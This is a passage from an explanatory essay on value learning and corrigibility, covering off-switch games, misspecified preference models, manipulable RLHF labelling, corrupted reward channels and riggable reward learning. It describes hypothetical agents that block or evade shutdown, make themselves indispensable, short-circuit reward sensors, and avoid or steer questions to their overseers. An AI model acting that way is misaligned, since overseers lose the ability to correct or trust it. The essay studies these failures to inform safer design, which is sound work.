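It is also hard to keep an agent uncertain about one thing while it learns about everything else. According to *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, a toy prior that never updates on certain abstract beliefs is easy to construct, but building this into a realistic general-purpose reasoner would be an impressive achievement. Such a reasoner has to become confident about many other things, including parts of its own reasoning, to work at all.

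A more natural way to maintain uncertainty is to assume that preferences change, as they often do. Suppose the robot adds 0.2 to the variance of its belief before each observation, to allow for changes since the last one. With the same measurement error as before, σ then settles at about 0.89 and Δ at 0.059, so the robot never stops asking. If preferences really change this quickly, its uncertainty is justified and the extra questions are worthwhile. If they change more slowly, the added uncertainty is again artificial. In either case, the assumption ensures that the robot will always have something to learn, but not that it will learn it by granting a veto, since it could block the switch and keep watching.

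### Other reasons to accept a veto

An agent may know exactly what people want and still be wrong about what its action will do. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note in a footnote that a robot lacking some crucial fact may choose an action that the human knows would be disastrous. The file assistant might know that the user wants to keep every file needed for a tax return but not know which files those are. *The Veto Variable* adds uncertainty about the agent's own competence. Its argument that an agent benefits from weakening human control applies only if the agent expects that people won't usefully correct either its goal or its mistakes in pursuing it.

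An agent's uncertainty about facts and its own mistakes should last longer than its uncertainty about preferences, because the world keeps producing new facts and new chances to make mistakes. But this uncertainty won't protect the human veto if the agent can get the missing facts another way, or thinks it is better than people at finding its own mistakes.

Yudkowsky wants a deeper kind of self-doubt, in which an AI that people try to shut down infers that acting on even its final, fully informed view of their preferences would be worse for them than leaving them to manage alone. But an ordinary agent would use the shutdown attempt to improve its view and then trust the improved version. Yudkowsky compares the belief he wants to Death in Damascus, a decision theory puzzle in which a man can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death, an excellent predictor, has told him that whichever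 he chooses will be wrong. Some decision theories can represent this situation, but nobody has turned that representation into a design for an AI that accepts shutdown.

Perhaps the most promising reply is that people want to be obeyed when they tell a machine to stop. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that an agent that cares about respecting human preferences is unlikely to be indifferent to whether it evades an order that expresses them. This reason to defer doesn't weaken as the agent learns, and may strengthen as it becomes surer of what people want. In the example with μ = σ = 1, the robot would leave the switch alone if it assigned a value of at least 0.058 to respecting the human's decision. It would need to value obedience far more if shutdown would end years of useful work.

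The agent also has to learn this preference correctly, so the reply provides no fallback if value learning fails. The reply mainly covers orders that people actually give. *The Veto Variable* points out that an agent can care about people's welfare and still reduce the chance that they ever use their veto, because doing so need not harm anyone. For example, the agent might make itself indispensable so that nobody would consider switching it off.

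Designers could also separate learning from acting by training a system to learn people's preferences, inspecting what it has learned, and only then giving those preferences to a more powerful agent. A good enough inspection could catch a serious error before the agent had both the confidence and the ability to resist correction.

Finally, designers can give the agent a reason to defer other than uncertainty about preferences. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), which includes the off-switch game as a special case, an agent learns from rewards when to act alone and when to submit to oversight. Its deference needn't fade as it learns what people want, but it depends on rewards that make deferring worthwhile in the situations where people most need to intervene.

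## Whether the agent can learn the wrong preferences and be sure of them

Russell and Yudkowsky disagree about whether an agent could settle on a false view of people's preferences that no evidence would correct. This can happen if the agent's hypotheses leave out the truth, even when everyone the agent watches is honest and nobody has planted evidence.

### The nearest wrong hypothesis

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, studied what happens to a Bayesian's beliefs in this case. As observations accumulate, the beliefs narrow to a set of hypotheses that depends on the truth, the model and the prior. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, show for very large families of hypotheses that the beliefs concentrate near those with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the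 truth:

D = Σₒ P(o) ln(P(o)/Q(o))

Here P(o) is the true probability of observation o and Q(o) is its probability under the hypothesis. D is the average amount by which one observation raises the log-odds of the truth against that hypothesis.

Suppose an assistant makes proposals to a user and considers only two types. A user who dislikes its proposals accepts 40% of them, and a user who likes them accepts 90%. The real user accepts 60%. Each acceptance multiplies the odds for "dislikes" by 0.4/0.9, or 4/9, and each refusal multiplies them by 0.6/0.1, or 6. The expected change in the log-odds per proposal is

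0.6 × ln(4/9) + 0.4 × ln 6 = 0.230

The difference between the divergences gives the same figure, since D is 0.081 for "dislikes" and 0.311 for "likes". If the assistant starts at even odds, the expected log-odds after 40 proposals are 9.2, or about 10,000 to 1 for "dislikes". The assistant is then nearly certain that the proposals are unwelcome, even though the user has accepted most of them.

Over 40 proposals, there is still a 13% probability that this user accepts 28 or more by chance, which would leave the assistant leaning towards "likes". But evidence against "likes" tends to accumulate, and after 80 proposals the expected log-odds correspond to about 100 million to 1 against it. In the long run, the assistant would reach the same conclusion about any user who accepts less than about 69% of proposals. This includes a user who accepts 67%, even though that is closer to 90% than to 40%,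 because refusals count heavily against a hypothesis that makes them rare.

Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, points out that more data reduces the effect of a bad prior but generally not that of a wrong model. The martingale property doesn't help either, because the assistant calculates its expectations from the same two hypotheses.

The assistant's beliefs may never settle. If the user accepts about 68.8% of proposals, the two hypotheses are equally close to the truth, so the log-odds wander with no trend toward either. The assistant will become almost sure of one hypothesis, later almost sure of the other, and keep switching indefinitely.

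An agent's own actions can reinforce a false belief. According to *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019), which hypothesis is nearest depends on the actions the agent has been taking. Suppose the assistant, now convinced that the user dislikes proposals, starts sending them in batches. The user finds batches tiresome and accepts only 40%, so the false hypothesis fits the new data perfectly. *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (2014) adds that such beliefs can remain wrong even if the agent keeps experimenting, so a dual controller's probing does not reliably correct them.

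### Small errors in the model of human choice

The assistant's two hypotheses were crude. Researchers have studied whether a more careful model would still do much harm if it were only slightly wrong, focusing on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour. Any such method needs a model of how people's preferences lead to their choices.

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) analyses the three most common models of how people choose. One assumes that people always choose optimally. The Boltzmann model assumes that they choose better actions more often, with a fixed amount of noise. The maximum-entropy model assumes that they trade some reward for variety in their choices. The optimality model tolerates no error. The Boltzmann model tolerates much more if the robot only needs to identify the best policy, because people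 then only have to choose the best action more often than any other. If the robot must also rank all the other policies correctly, the Boltzmann model tolerates only a wrong value for the amount of noise, and the maximum-entropy model tolerates only a wrong value for the weight on variety.

None of the three tolerates a wrong discount factor or a wrong account of what actions lead to. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a small error in either can produce a large error in the inferred reward. They measure the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1 and show that, however small the error in the discount factor, no guarantee can be tighter than 0.5, a distance at which two reward functions have almost nothing in common.

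The reason is that behaviour never determines a reward completely. If γ is the discount factor that the robot assumes, it can't distinguish a reward R from

R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where Φ assigns any number to each state, s is the present state and s′ the next one. Along any path, each addition cancels against the next, so both rewards lead to the same behaviour. But if people's real discount factor is γ′, the cancellation is incomplete and leaves (γ − γ′)Φ(s′). With an error of 0.01 and a Φ of 1,000 for some state, the robot could credit people with an extra 10 points of desire to be in that state.

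This is a worst case. A robot that favoured simple rewards would probably not pick one with such a large Φ, and Skalse and Abate (2023) note that the negative results may not hold if designers can restrict the possible rewards. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong and Bhatia (2022) find that small, adversarially chosen biases can make the inferred reward arbitrarily wrong, but that under assumptions they consider reasonable, the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model of the human. Better models of people are therefore worth having, but a designer can't conclude from a model's accuracy alone that the inferred reward is accurate.

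Systematic biases are a more ordinary danger. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a person who looks only a few steps ahead walks to a nearby reward because they can't see a better one further away. A robot that assumes Boltzmann choice concludes that the distant reward can't be much better. In the experiments, when the robot knew which kind of irrationality the person had, the irrationality was a fairly minor problem and sometimes even helped the robot learn. Using the wrong model of the person hurt the robot's learning far more.

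### When obedience beats inference

A robot that misreads what people want might do better to follow orders. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) compared following orders with acting on the robot's own estimate of what a person wants. In their game, a person repeatedly orders a robot to take one of ten actions, and the robot may choose another. The value of each action is a weighted sum of its features, and only the person knows the weights. The person usually gives good orders but sometimes makes mistakes.

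With a correct model, the robot that infers the weights eventually outperforms the obedient robot, because it learns to ignore the person's mistakes. If its model lacks features the person cares about, it disobeys too often and can do worse than the obedient robot. For example, the file assistant might consider only the age and size of files when the user also cares who shared them. If the user asks it to keep some files and delete others of the same age and size, no weighting of age and size explains the orders, so the assistant attributes them to carelessness.

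Irrelevant features do much less harm. They make the robot more obedient than necessary at first, but it still reaches the best possible performance in the end. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving a robot too many features rather than too few.

They also found that the robot that is optimal when its model is correct, which combines the person's orders with a prior, is less reliable than one that uses only the orders. Suppose the person chooses order o with probability proportional to exp(θ·φ(o)/β), where θ holds the weights, φ(o) the features and β the amount of noise. The probabilities then depend on θ and β only through the ratio θ/β. If a robot without a prior assumes the wrong β and picks the weights that best explain the orders, all its weights will be off by the same factor, so its ranking of actions stays the same. With a prior, the wrong β can change the robot's actions,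 because β determines how much the orders count relative to the prior.

### A sign error and the off switch

In the off-switch game, a robot defers because it learns something about its action from an order to stop. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a programming mistake can remove that reason. In the paper's example, a robot chooses between a risky action and a modest one. The value of the risky action depends on a fact θ, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability and is known only to the person. One robot in ten has a plus sign in its code where there should be a minus.

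| Action | θ = 0 | θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Risky, true value | 2 | −50 |
| Risky, value in the faulty code | 2 | 54 |
| Modest | 1 | 1 |

The faulty robot prefers the risky action for both values of θ, so nothing it could learn about θ, including from an order to stop, would change its choice. Even if every sound robot does the best it can, the average outcome is −1.05, and adding a shutdown button that the robot may ignore doesn't help.

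Carey then considers a robot whose code forces it to obey the button. The person can now order the modest action and press the button if the robot does anything else, which gives an average of 0.9. But if there is a route that avoids the button, the faulty robot takes it and the average is negative again. A large reward for shutting down makes the sound robots shut down too, so nobody benefits. Compensating the robot for shutdown, as Armstrong proposed, works if the detour is slightly worse for the robot than the normal route and fails if it is slightly better.

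The severity of these results depends on the numbers. With a loss of 10 instead of 50, the average without a button would be 0.95. The example is good evidence that one wrong symbol can eliminate deference, but it doesn't establish how often this would be disastrous. A defender of assistance games could reply that a robot should give some probability to errors in its own code, since an order to stop would then be informative. Carey answers that designers would have to anticipate every error that could matter, and that exact reasoning over all possible worlds and values is intractable. Carey would prefer a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately, and a robot that has no reason to remove the module and a slight reason to keep it, even if much of its other code is wrong.

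### The inference ceiling

A robot can have the right list of goals and still be impossible to correct if it misjudges how people take it into account. In the block-building game described earlier, target A needs both remaining blocks at the side, while target B needs one at the side and one on top. A literal robot, which assumes that the person moves as if working alone, doubles its odds for A when it sees a block at the side. If its belief in A was b, it rises to

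b ÷ (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b/(1 + b)

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* calls this an inference ceiling because the formula assumes a person who never makes mistakes, and assuming a less rational person would only make the move less informative.

The robot builds A only if its belief exceeds one half, which requires 4b > 1 + b, or b > 1/3. Below this threshold, neither of the person's moves gets A built. The robot's block then ends the game, so the person cannot signal again.

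More generally, suppose k moves are best for the person's goal, and those k are among the m best moves for a rival goal. The ceiling is then mb/(mb + k(1 − b)), and the robot's belief passes one half only if b exceeds k/(k + m). If the two goals share all their best moves, the robot learns nothing from them.

A robot can exceed the ceiling by treating the person's moves as deliberate signals. The designer first imagines a person who expects to work with the literal robot above. The designer assumes that this literal robot usually, but not always, picks the action that looks better to it. Each correct block earns a point and each wrong one loses a point. For b = 0.25 and a fairly noisy literal robot, the person can expect the following scores.

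| Person's move | Person wants A | Person wants B |
|---|---|---|
| Side | 0.80 | 1.20 |
| Top | −0.24 | 1.76 |

Someone who wants B now prefers to place a block on top, because this makes the literal robot almost certain to respond correctly. Only someone who wants A would place one at the side. The designer then builds a robot that expects people to reason this way, so it becomes certain of A when it sees a block at the side. Without the noise in the imagined robot, both moves would have the same expected score for each target, so neither would indicate which target the person wants.

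The method is exact for what the paper calls action-separable games, where every goal has its own signals and signalling has no penalty. An algorithm can check these conditions and find the solution in time proportional to the product of the numbers of goals, human actions and robot actions. But because no two goals can share a signal, there can't be more goals than moves. This rules out one-step solutions for tasks like the Minecraft game, which has 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses.

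The robot also has to assume that people are very good at this reasoning. With a rationality parameter of 1, a block at the side raises the robot's belief in A from 0.25 to only about 0.40, which is no higher than the literal robot's maximum. With a parameter of 5, the belief rises to 0.86.

### People who are not signalling

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, warn against reading too much into people's actions. In their example, a robot knows that it may walk on the pavement but is unsure about the grass. If both are allowed, a person who is not trying to teach the robot is equally likely to use either. Seeing this person on the pavement should lower the robot's belief that grass is allowed from one half to one third. A robot that assumes the person is teaching it becomes certain that grass is forbidden, because a teacher would have walked on the grass to show that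 it was allowed.

They prove that this mistake is never less harmful than the opposite one. Let U be the score that the person and the robot share. Then

U(teacher, literal robot) ≥ U(non-teacher, literal robot) ≥ U(non-teacher, signal-reading robot)

The first inequality holds because a teacher chooses actions that work at least as well with a literal robot as ordinary behaviour does. The second holds because the literal robot is the best possible partner for someone who isn't teaching.

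The block game illustrates the result. Suppose a quarter of people want A, the rest want B, and the robot knows these proportions. The table gives the share of games that end with the wrong shape.

| Person | Literal robot | Signal-reading robot |
|---|---|---|
| Signals deliberately | 25% | 0% |
| Acts as if alone | 25% | 37.5% |

The signal-reading robot is better on average if more than a third of people signal. If only a tenth of people want A, the literal robot fails less often and the share who must signal rises to 78%.

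Milli and Dragan tested this on demonstrations from 60 people who had walked through a grid where tiles of three colours could be safe or dangerous. Some participants knew that a learner would watch them and that they would earn a bonus if the learner did well. As the proof predicts, the signal-reading robot did worse with people who weren't teaching than the literal robot did with people who were. But it also did no better than the literal robot with the people who were trying to teach, even though its model of them came from cognitive science and had been fitted to their behaviour. That model fitted better than the literal model for only 70% of these people. Simulations suggest that this variation explains only part of the problem, so people probably depart from the model in other ways too.

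*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* replies that a signal-reading robot gives people more control even if its model of them is inaccurate. In the block game, someone who wants A can always get it from this robot, and someone who wants B can get it by learning to place a block on top. With the literal robot, someone who wants A can't get it, however well they understand the robot. This argument is good when people work with the same robot often enough to learn its conventions and a wrong shape does little harm in the meantime. It is much weaker for an assistant that might delete files after misreading one casual action. The paper tested its method only in a simple simulated version of the block game, so the human data still favour the literal robot.

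### Detecting a poor fit

Bayes' rule compares hypotheses only with each other, so the odds can be 10,000 to 1 even when neither hypothesis fits the data. An agent can check separately how well each one fits. Suppose a user accepts 24 of an assistant's 40 proposals. If the user disliked the proposals, the chance of 24 or more acceptances would be 0.8%. If the user liked them, the chance of 24 or fewer would be less than one in a million. Both hypotheses fit poorly, so the assistant should conclude that it has missed something.

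The agent's confidence can grow faster than the evidence that its model fits poorly. After 20 proposals with 12 acceptances, the odds for "dislikes" are already about 100 to 1. But a user who disliked the proposals would accept at least 12 of them about 6% of the time, so a test at the usual 5% level would not detect the poor fit.

Milli and colleagues designed a check for missing features. Their robot always obeys its first ten orders. For each one, it works out what it would have done if it had seen only that order. If its model is good, it should nearly always agree with the person, so if it often disagrees, it keeps obeying permanently. In simulations, this robot did better than the original when features were missing and equally well when they weren't. But the test can only detect errors that affect the robot's predictions. Carey imagines a robot that represents a good action and a bad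 one as the same action. It predicts the person's orders perfectly, passes the test, and then carries out the bad action every time.

Another approach is to let a poor fit lower the robot's confidence automatically. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* cites 2018 work by Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues on robots that do this. Such a robot infers the person's goal and estimates how noisy their choices are at the same time. If the choices fit none of the goals it considers, it estimates that they are very noisy, so it treats each one as weak evidence and its belief stays close to the prior.

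This should prevent much false certainty, but it may also make the robot less deferential. In the off-switch game, a robot has less reason to defer to someone it considers error-prone, so a robot that attributes a poor fit to the person's errors may become less willing to let them decide even as it becomes less sure of what they want. It would be safer for the robot to attribute the poor fit to its own model, but it can't tell from a single estimate of noise whether the person is careless or is careful and values something the robot has never considered.

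Statisticians can lower confidence more simply by raising each likelihood to a power w below 1, which, as Jewson explains, makes the belief less concentrated. With w = 0.25, the assistant's typical odds after 40 proposals are about 10 to 1 instead of 10,000 to 1. But they still reach 10,000 to 1 after 160 proposals, so in this example the method only delays the mistake.

Lowering the power applied to the likelihood can help more in other cases. In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) fitted curves to data whose true pattern was a flat line. Half the points lay exactly on the line and half were noisy, but the model assumed equal noise everywhere. Ordinary Bayesian inference moved towards increasingly complicated curves as data accumulated, even though the flat line was among its hypotheses and had a substantial prior. In one example,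 their method, SafeBayes, learned a power of about 0.4 from the data and predicted well. But it lowers the power substantially only when the beliefs fail to concentrate. The assistant's beliefs concentrate quickly on "dislikes", so SafeBayes would probably not detect the problem.

### Adding hypotheses

The most direct remedy is to include the true hypothesis among those the agent considers, which the guarantees for pessimistic agents also require. Suppose the assistant gives a prior of 1% to a third type of user, who accepts 60% of proposals, and divides the rest equally between the other two types. After 40 typical proposals, the odds of this third type against "dislikes" are about 1 to 2, and after 100 they are about 67 to 1. A designer can therefore think the right hypothesis unlikely, as long as they include it and keep the agent from doing anything irreversible while it learns.

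It is harder to add hypotheses about how people make mistakes. Skalse and Abate cite Armstrong and Mindermann's result that when a robot tries to learn people's preferences and biases from the same behaviour, some badly wrong explanations will always fit. A preference for simplicity doesn't rule them out. For example, someone who always does what is best for their goal behaves exactly like someone who has the opposite goal and always does what is worst for it. Observing more behaviour can't distinguish the two, so the designer has to assume how rational people are, and that assumption may be wrong.

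Choosing the model that best predicts people's behaviour doesn't solve this either, because a better predictor can be worse at inferring their goals. Milli and Dragan construct an example with two possible goals and nine observations, in which one model makes the observed behaviour four times as probable as another does. When a robot uses these models to infer the goals, it gives the true goals a joint probability of 0.125 with the better predictor and 0.148 with the worse one. The worse predictor is wrong about how often people take an action that reveals their goal, but this error doesn't harm the inference, and the model is more accurate about the ambiguous action. Designers could instead select models by how well they recover people's goals. Milli and Dragan note that this is a harder optimisation problem, and it also requires data from people whose goals the designers already know.

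## Whether the evidence about preferences can be manipulated

Honest people can mislead a value-learning agent without meaning to, if its model of them is wrong. People may also misreport what they want in order to influence what the agent learns, and the agent may deliberately influence what people teach it.

### Labellers who exaggerate

Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually combines the judgements of many people, called labellers, who disagree. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) describes each option by a list of features and each labeller by the weights they put on those features. The system estimates the weights from the labellers' choices between pairs of options, then picks whatever gives the labellers the highest total utility.

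In the simplest example, labeller 1 cares only about the first feature and labeller 2 only about the second. Option A has half a unit of each feature, and option B has three quarters of a unit of the first and none of the second.

| Option | Labeller 1's utility | Labeller 2's utility | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| B | 3/4 | 0 | 3/4 |

If both are honest, the system picks A. But suppose labeller 1 pretends to dislike the second feature as much as they like the first. Their apparent utility from A drops to zero, which lowers the apparent total for A to 1/2, so the system picks B. Labeller 1 gains 1/4 and labeller 2 loses 1/2. A method that protects the worst-off labeller can be manipulated in a similar way, because labeller 1 can pretend to be the one who suffers under A.

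One labeller who misreports their preferences can destroy nearly all of the total value, even with a limit on how large anyone's weights can be. Suppose option A is worth nothing to labeller 1 and a total of 1 to everyone else. Option B is worth 0.01 to labeller 1 and nothing to anyone else, but it has plenty of a third feature that nobody cares about. If labeller 1 claims to care intensely about that feature, B can look slightly better than A and be chosen, which reduces the total value from about 1 to 0.01.

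### What honest reporting costs

A method is strategyproof if, whatever the other labellers report, no labeller can raise their own expected utility by misreporting. Formally, for every labeller i and every false set of weights,

E[uᵢ | i reports honestly] ≥ E[uᵢ | i reports the false weights]

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with k labellers, a strategyproof method can guarantee at most 1/k of the best possible total utility, however much data it has.

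The proof turns elections into preference-learning problems and applies the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory. By that theorem, a strategyproof voting rule without randomness either always follows the same voter or never chooses anything outside one fixed pair of options. Suppose a system always follows labeller 1, who values A at 1 and B at just under 1, while nine other labellers value B at nearly 1 and A at almost nothing. The system picks A, for a total value of about 1, though B would have given about 10. A system restricted to a fixed pair does badly whenever everyone dislikes both options. Randomness doesn't help, because a strategyproof lottery can only mix rules of these two kinds.

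This is a worst case over all possible preferences and options, so a designer who can rule some out may do better.

### A median instead of a total

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose using the median of the labellers' weights on each feature. If three labellers weight a feature at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, and the third then claims 9 instead, the average rises from 0.53 to 3.23 but the median stays at 0.5.

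If the system can adjust each feature independently of the others, the best policy for the median weights turns a feature all the way up if its median weight is positive and all the way down if it is negative. With an odd number of labellers, this amounts to a majority vote on each feature. Lying never helps a labeller who wants more of a feature, because it can change the result only if they vote against the feature, which could only turn it down.

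In practice the system has only estimates of the weights. It therefore considers every set of weights that is plausible for each labeller and chooses the policy with the best worst-case result. This makes the method approximately strategyproof. With d features and n comparisons per labeller, the most that anyone can gain by lying is, with probability at least 1 − δ,

constant × κ × √((d + log(k/δ))/n)

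where κ is large if the comparisons reveal little about some of the policies that a lie could bring about. Four times as many comparisons roughly halve the limit. Labellers can't increase κ, because they don't choose which options they compare.

The method has the advantage of needing no payments, but its assumptions are demanding. The two-option example above violates the assumption about features, since the system can't change one feature without changing the other. Majority voting also ignores how much people care. If two labellers give a feature a weight of 0.1 and a third gives it −1, the system increases the feature although this lowers total utility. According to the paper's bound, such losses fade as the number of labellers grows, because the median approaches the average. This holds if preferences are spread symmetrically around the average. But if two thirds of a population have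 a weight of 0.1 and one third have −1, a gap between the median and the average remains however many people the system asks. The bound therefore seems to need a further assumption.

The definition also covers only one labeller lying at a time. Suppose each feature can range from −1 to 1, and three labellers have weights of (5, −1), (−1, 5) and (−5, −5). If all three vote honestly, both features are set to −1. If the first two agree to claim that they want more of both features, both are set to 1. The first two labellers each gain 8, and the third loses 20.

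### When a person has nothing to gain by lying

Labeller 1 could gain by lying because the system was also serving labeller 2. Benavoli and colleagues show that, in variants of their signalling game, a person has no incentive to lie to a robot that aims to maximise that same person's utility, because a lie would lead the robot to act on preferences the person does not have.

This condition fails when the evidence comes from anyone whose interests differ. In the same paper's running example, a robot helps an employee of an online shop decide whether to refund a customer for a faulty product. The employee has no reason to mislead the robot, but the customer may have one. The customer's honesty is therefore one of the unknown facts in the model, and the shop can ask for the product back before deciding.

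Someone who shares the robot's objective may still exaggerate if they expect it to misread them. If the file assistant starts with a probability of 0.999 that the user wants old files deleted, a user who wants them kept might open unneeded folders to convince it otherwise. This deception helps only because the assistant started with a bad prior.

### Rewards from a corrupted channel

Evidence can be false without anyone having a motive to lie, as when a sensor fails. Someone may also take over the channel that carries a reward. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) treats all such cases together. Each state has a true reward between 0 and 1, and the agent observes a reward that may differ from it. In one example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then outputs the maximum reward.

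If there are no limits on how its rewards can be corrupted, the robot can't learn anything useful from them. It can't rule out, for example, that the reward for standing in the shower is real and the reward for baking a cake is faulty. For every possible world there is a mirror world in which each true reward r becomes 1 − r and the corruption changes to match, so the robot observes the same thing in both and behaves the same way. Its true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1 per step, so a higher total in one means an equally lower total in the other. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the worst-case regret of any policy is at least half the worst-case regret of the worst policy.

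They therefore assume that some states are safe and that at most q of the others are corrupt. These assumptions still aren't enough if the robot learns about each state only by being in it. In an unfavourable set of worlds with 100 risky states, the robot can end up losing 0.99 of a possible 1 per step. The same happens to a Bayesian agent that tries to maximise the true reward and treats the observed reward only as evidence of it. When the reward observed in a corrupt state is high, the agent has no other evidence to contradict it.

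The remedy is to let the agent learn about a state while it is in a different one. In an example with two states, each has a true reward of 0 or 1, and at most one state is corrupt. In the table, (0, 1) means a reward of 0 in state 1 and 1 in state 2.

| What the agent can observe | Seen from state 1 | Seen from state 2 | True rewards still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the state it is in | 0 for state 1 | 1 for state 2 | (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) |
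| Both states | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |

In the first row, either report could be the false one, so the agent can rule out only (1, 0), which would require both to be false. In the second row, any answer except (0, 1) would mean both states were corrupt. But if the two states had disagreed, the agent would have known only that one of them was wrong.

More generally, the agent can learn the reward of a state if it can observe that reward from at least one safe state, or from more than 2q states, in which case most of the observations must be correct. The proof gives a finite limit on how long this takes, but the limit can be very large. It is about 20 million steps for a world with ten states, two actions and an expected journey of at most five steps between any two states.

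For the file assistant, a note in a folder saying that the folder's contents are obsolete is like a state reporting on itself. The assistant would do better to ask the user or compare the note with other sources. If a dishonest colleague can tamper with only one of three sources, any two that agree are right.

Assistance games don't automatically provide such independent evidence. Everitt and colleagues describe a robot that always sees the person choose an action suggesting that they like state 2, but only when it is in state 2. Either the person does like state 2, or the robot's view of the person is corrupt there. Both explanations predict the same observations, and state 1 provides no evidence about either. If the robot considers corruption less likely, it stays in state 2 permanently, possibly against the person's wishes.

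Where no second source exists, randomness offers some protection. A quantilising agent picks at random among all the states with a high observed reward instead of choosing the one with the highest. If at most 0.1% of states are corrupt, high rewards are common, and the agent can stay in any state it chooses, then its average regret is at most about 0.06 per step. This works against someone who has corrupted a few states, because the agent will probably not pick them, but not against someone who can corrupt states everywhere.

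### An agent that avoids the question

An agent that learns its values while it operates already has some values, and these affect how it learns. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, imagines an agent that is evenly split between valuing cakes and valuing deaths. It can produce either one cake or three deaths. It can also ask its programmers first, and it has worked out that they will tell it to value cakes.

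| Action | What the agent does next | Value to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | Bakes one cake | 1 × 1 = 1 |
| Don't ask | Causes three deaths | 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 |

So the agent doesn't ask. If cakes were the easier option, it would ask, even if that meant losses elsewhere.

The problem is that the agent can predict the lesson without having learned it. Armstrong therefore requires that, for every possible value u and every action a,

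E[later probability that u is correct | a] = present probability that u is correct

This is the martingale property from the first section, applied to values. The agent above violates it, because asking is certain to raise its probability for cakes from 0.5 to 1. If the agent satisfied the property, it would already be sure that cakes were right, and would bake one whether or not it asked. An agent that didn't know what the programmers would say could still benefit from asking. It would expect 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2 from asking, compared with 1.5 from not asking.

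The cake-or-death agent lacks this property because its design makes the correct values depend on what someone tells it. It gives cakes and deaths equal weight until it hears the answer, even if it can predict the answer well.

The condition isn't quite enough. Suppose the agent can make three of an easy product or one of a hard one, but doesn't yet know whether cakes or deaths are the easy one. A reliable source is about to tell it that the hard product is the right one to value. Cakes and deaths remain equally likely to be right, so the condition holds. But the agent would end up with a value of 1 if it heard the message and 1.5 if it avoided it. Armstrong therefore also requires the equation to hold given any fact, such as that cakes are easy to make. He adds that this may be too strict to be useful and that nobody knows how to build such an agent.

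A designer could instead compensate the agent for each change of values, as utility indifference does for shutdown, so that it has no reason to seek or block the change. But the agent will then sacrifice any amount of what it may value later for a tiny gain in what it values now.

An agent that asks could still steer the answer by choosing whom to ask, waiting until that person is tired, or using leading questions. The file assistant might ask "Shall I clear out this clutter?" instead of the neutral "Do you still need these files?"

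### Learning that cannot be rigged

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines two properties that a learning process should have. The process is unriggable if the agent's actions can't change the average of the reward functions it might learn, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is. The process is uninfluenceable if the correct reward function depends only on facts about the world, and the agent's evidence only reveals those facts. Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable.

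One example is a child who will adopt whichever career a parent recommends. Success as a banker is worth 10 and success as a doctor is worth 1. If the parents are known to agree, asking either one reveals the answer, so the process is uninfluenceable. If the mother is sure to say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose the career by choosing which parent to ask, so the process is riggable.

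Rigging can make an agent act against every goal it might have. Suppose asking the mother carries a penalty of 1. The child would then be better off asking the father, whichever career is correct. But the child expects 10 − 1 = 9 from asking the mother and only 1 from asking the father, so it asks the mother. Armstrong and colleagues prove that the best policy for an unriggable process never does this, and that any riggable process will lead to it under some relabelling of its reward functions.

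Unriggable processes can still go wrong. For example, a chess program might play white if a coin lands heads and black if it lands tails, with the goal that its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the two goals without swapping the sides, so that it will want its opponent to win. Each goal still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. But the program will make the swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

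The proposed fix is to define the correct reward by what would have happened without the agent's interference. An agent that must maximise "the reward someone will write in this envelope in an hour" can write that reward itself. If it must instead maximise the reward someone would have written if nobody had switched the agent on, writing in the envelope gives it no information about the correct reward.

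Armstrong and colleagues tested this in a small grid where an agent could visit either parent, collect money or collect a stethoscope. Each step had a penalty of 0.1. They defined the mother's answer as correct because the counterfactual policy was to go straight to her. The table gives the value of the best policy each agent learned.

| What the parents would say | Ordinary agent, by its own measure | Ordinary agent, true reward | Counterfactual agent |
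|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Both the same, either answer equally likely | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the ordinary agent knew what the mother would say but still walked over to hear it, because only hearing her answer would determine the reward. In the second, it avoided both parents and took the money. In the third, it asked the father because he was closer, and was wrong whenever the parents disagreed.

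The experiment is tiny, but the failures follow from the definitions, so a larger one would probably show them too. The repair has a serious drawback. Armstrong and colleagues note that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Designers who want an uninfluenceable process must therefore settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as asking someone, and lose much of their ability to correct the process later.

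An assistance game is uninfluenceable by construction, because the person's preferences are fixed before the game starts. A robot with an accurate model knows that bribing someone to say "delete" changes the answer and not the preference. But a robot that models the bribed answer as sincere can still steer what it learns.

### Assistants that hide information

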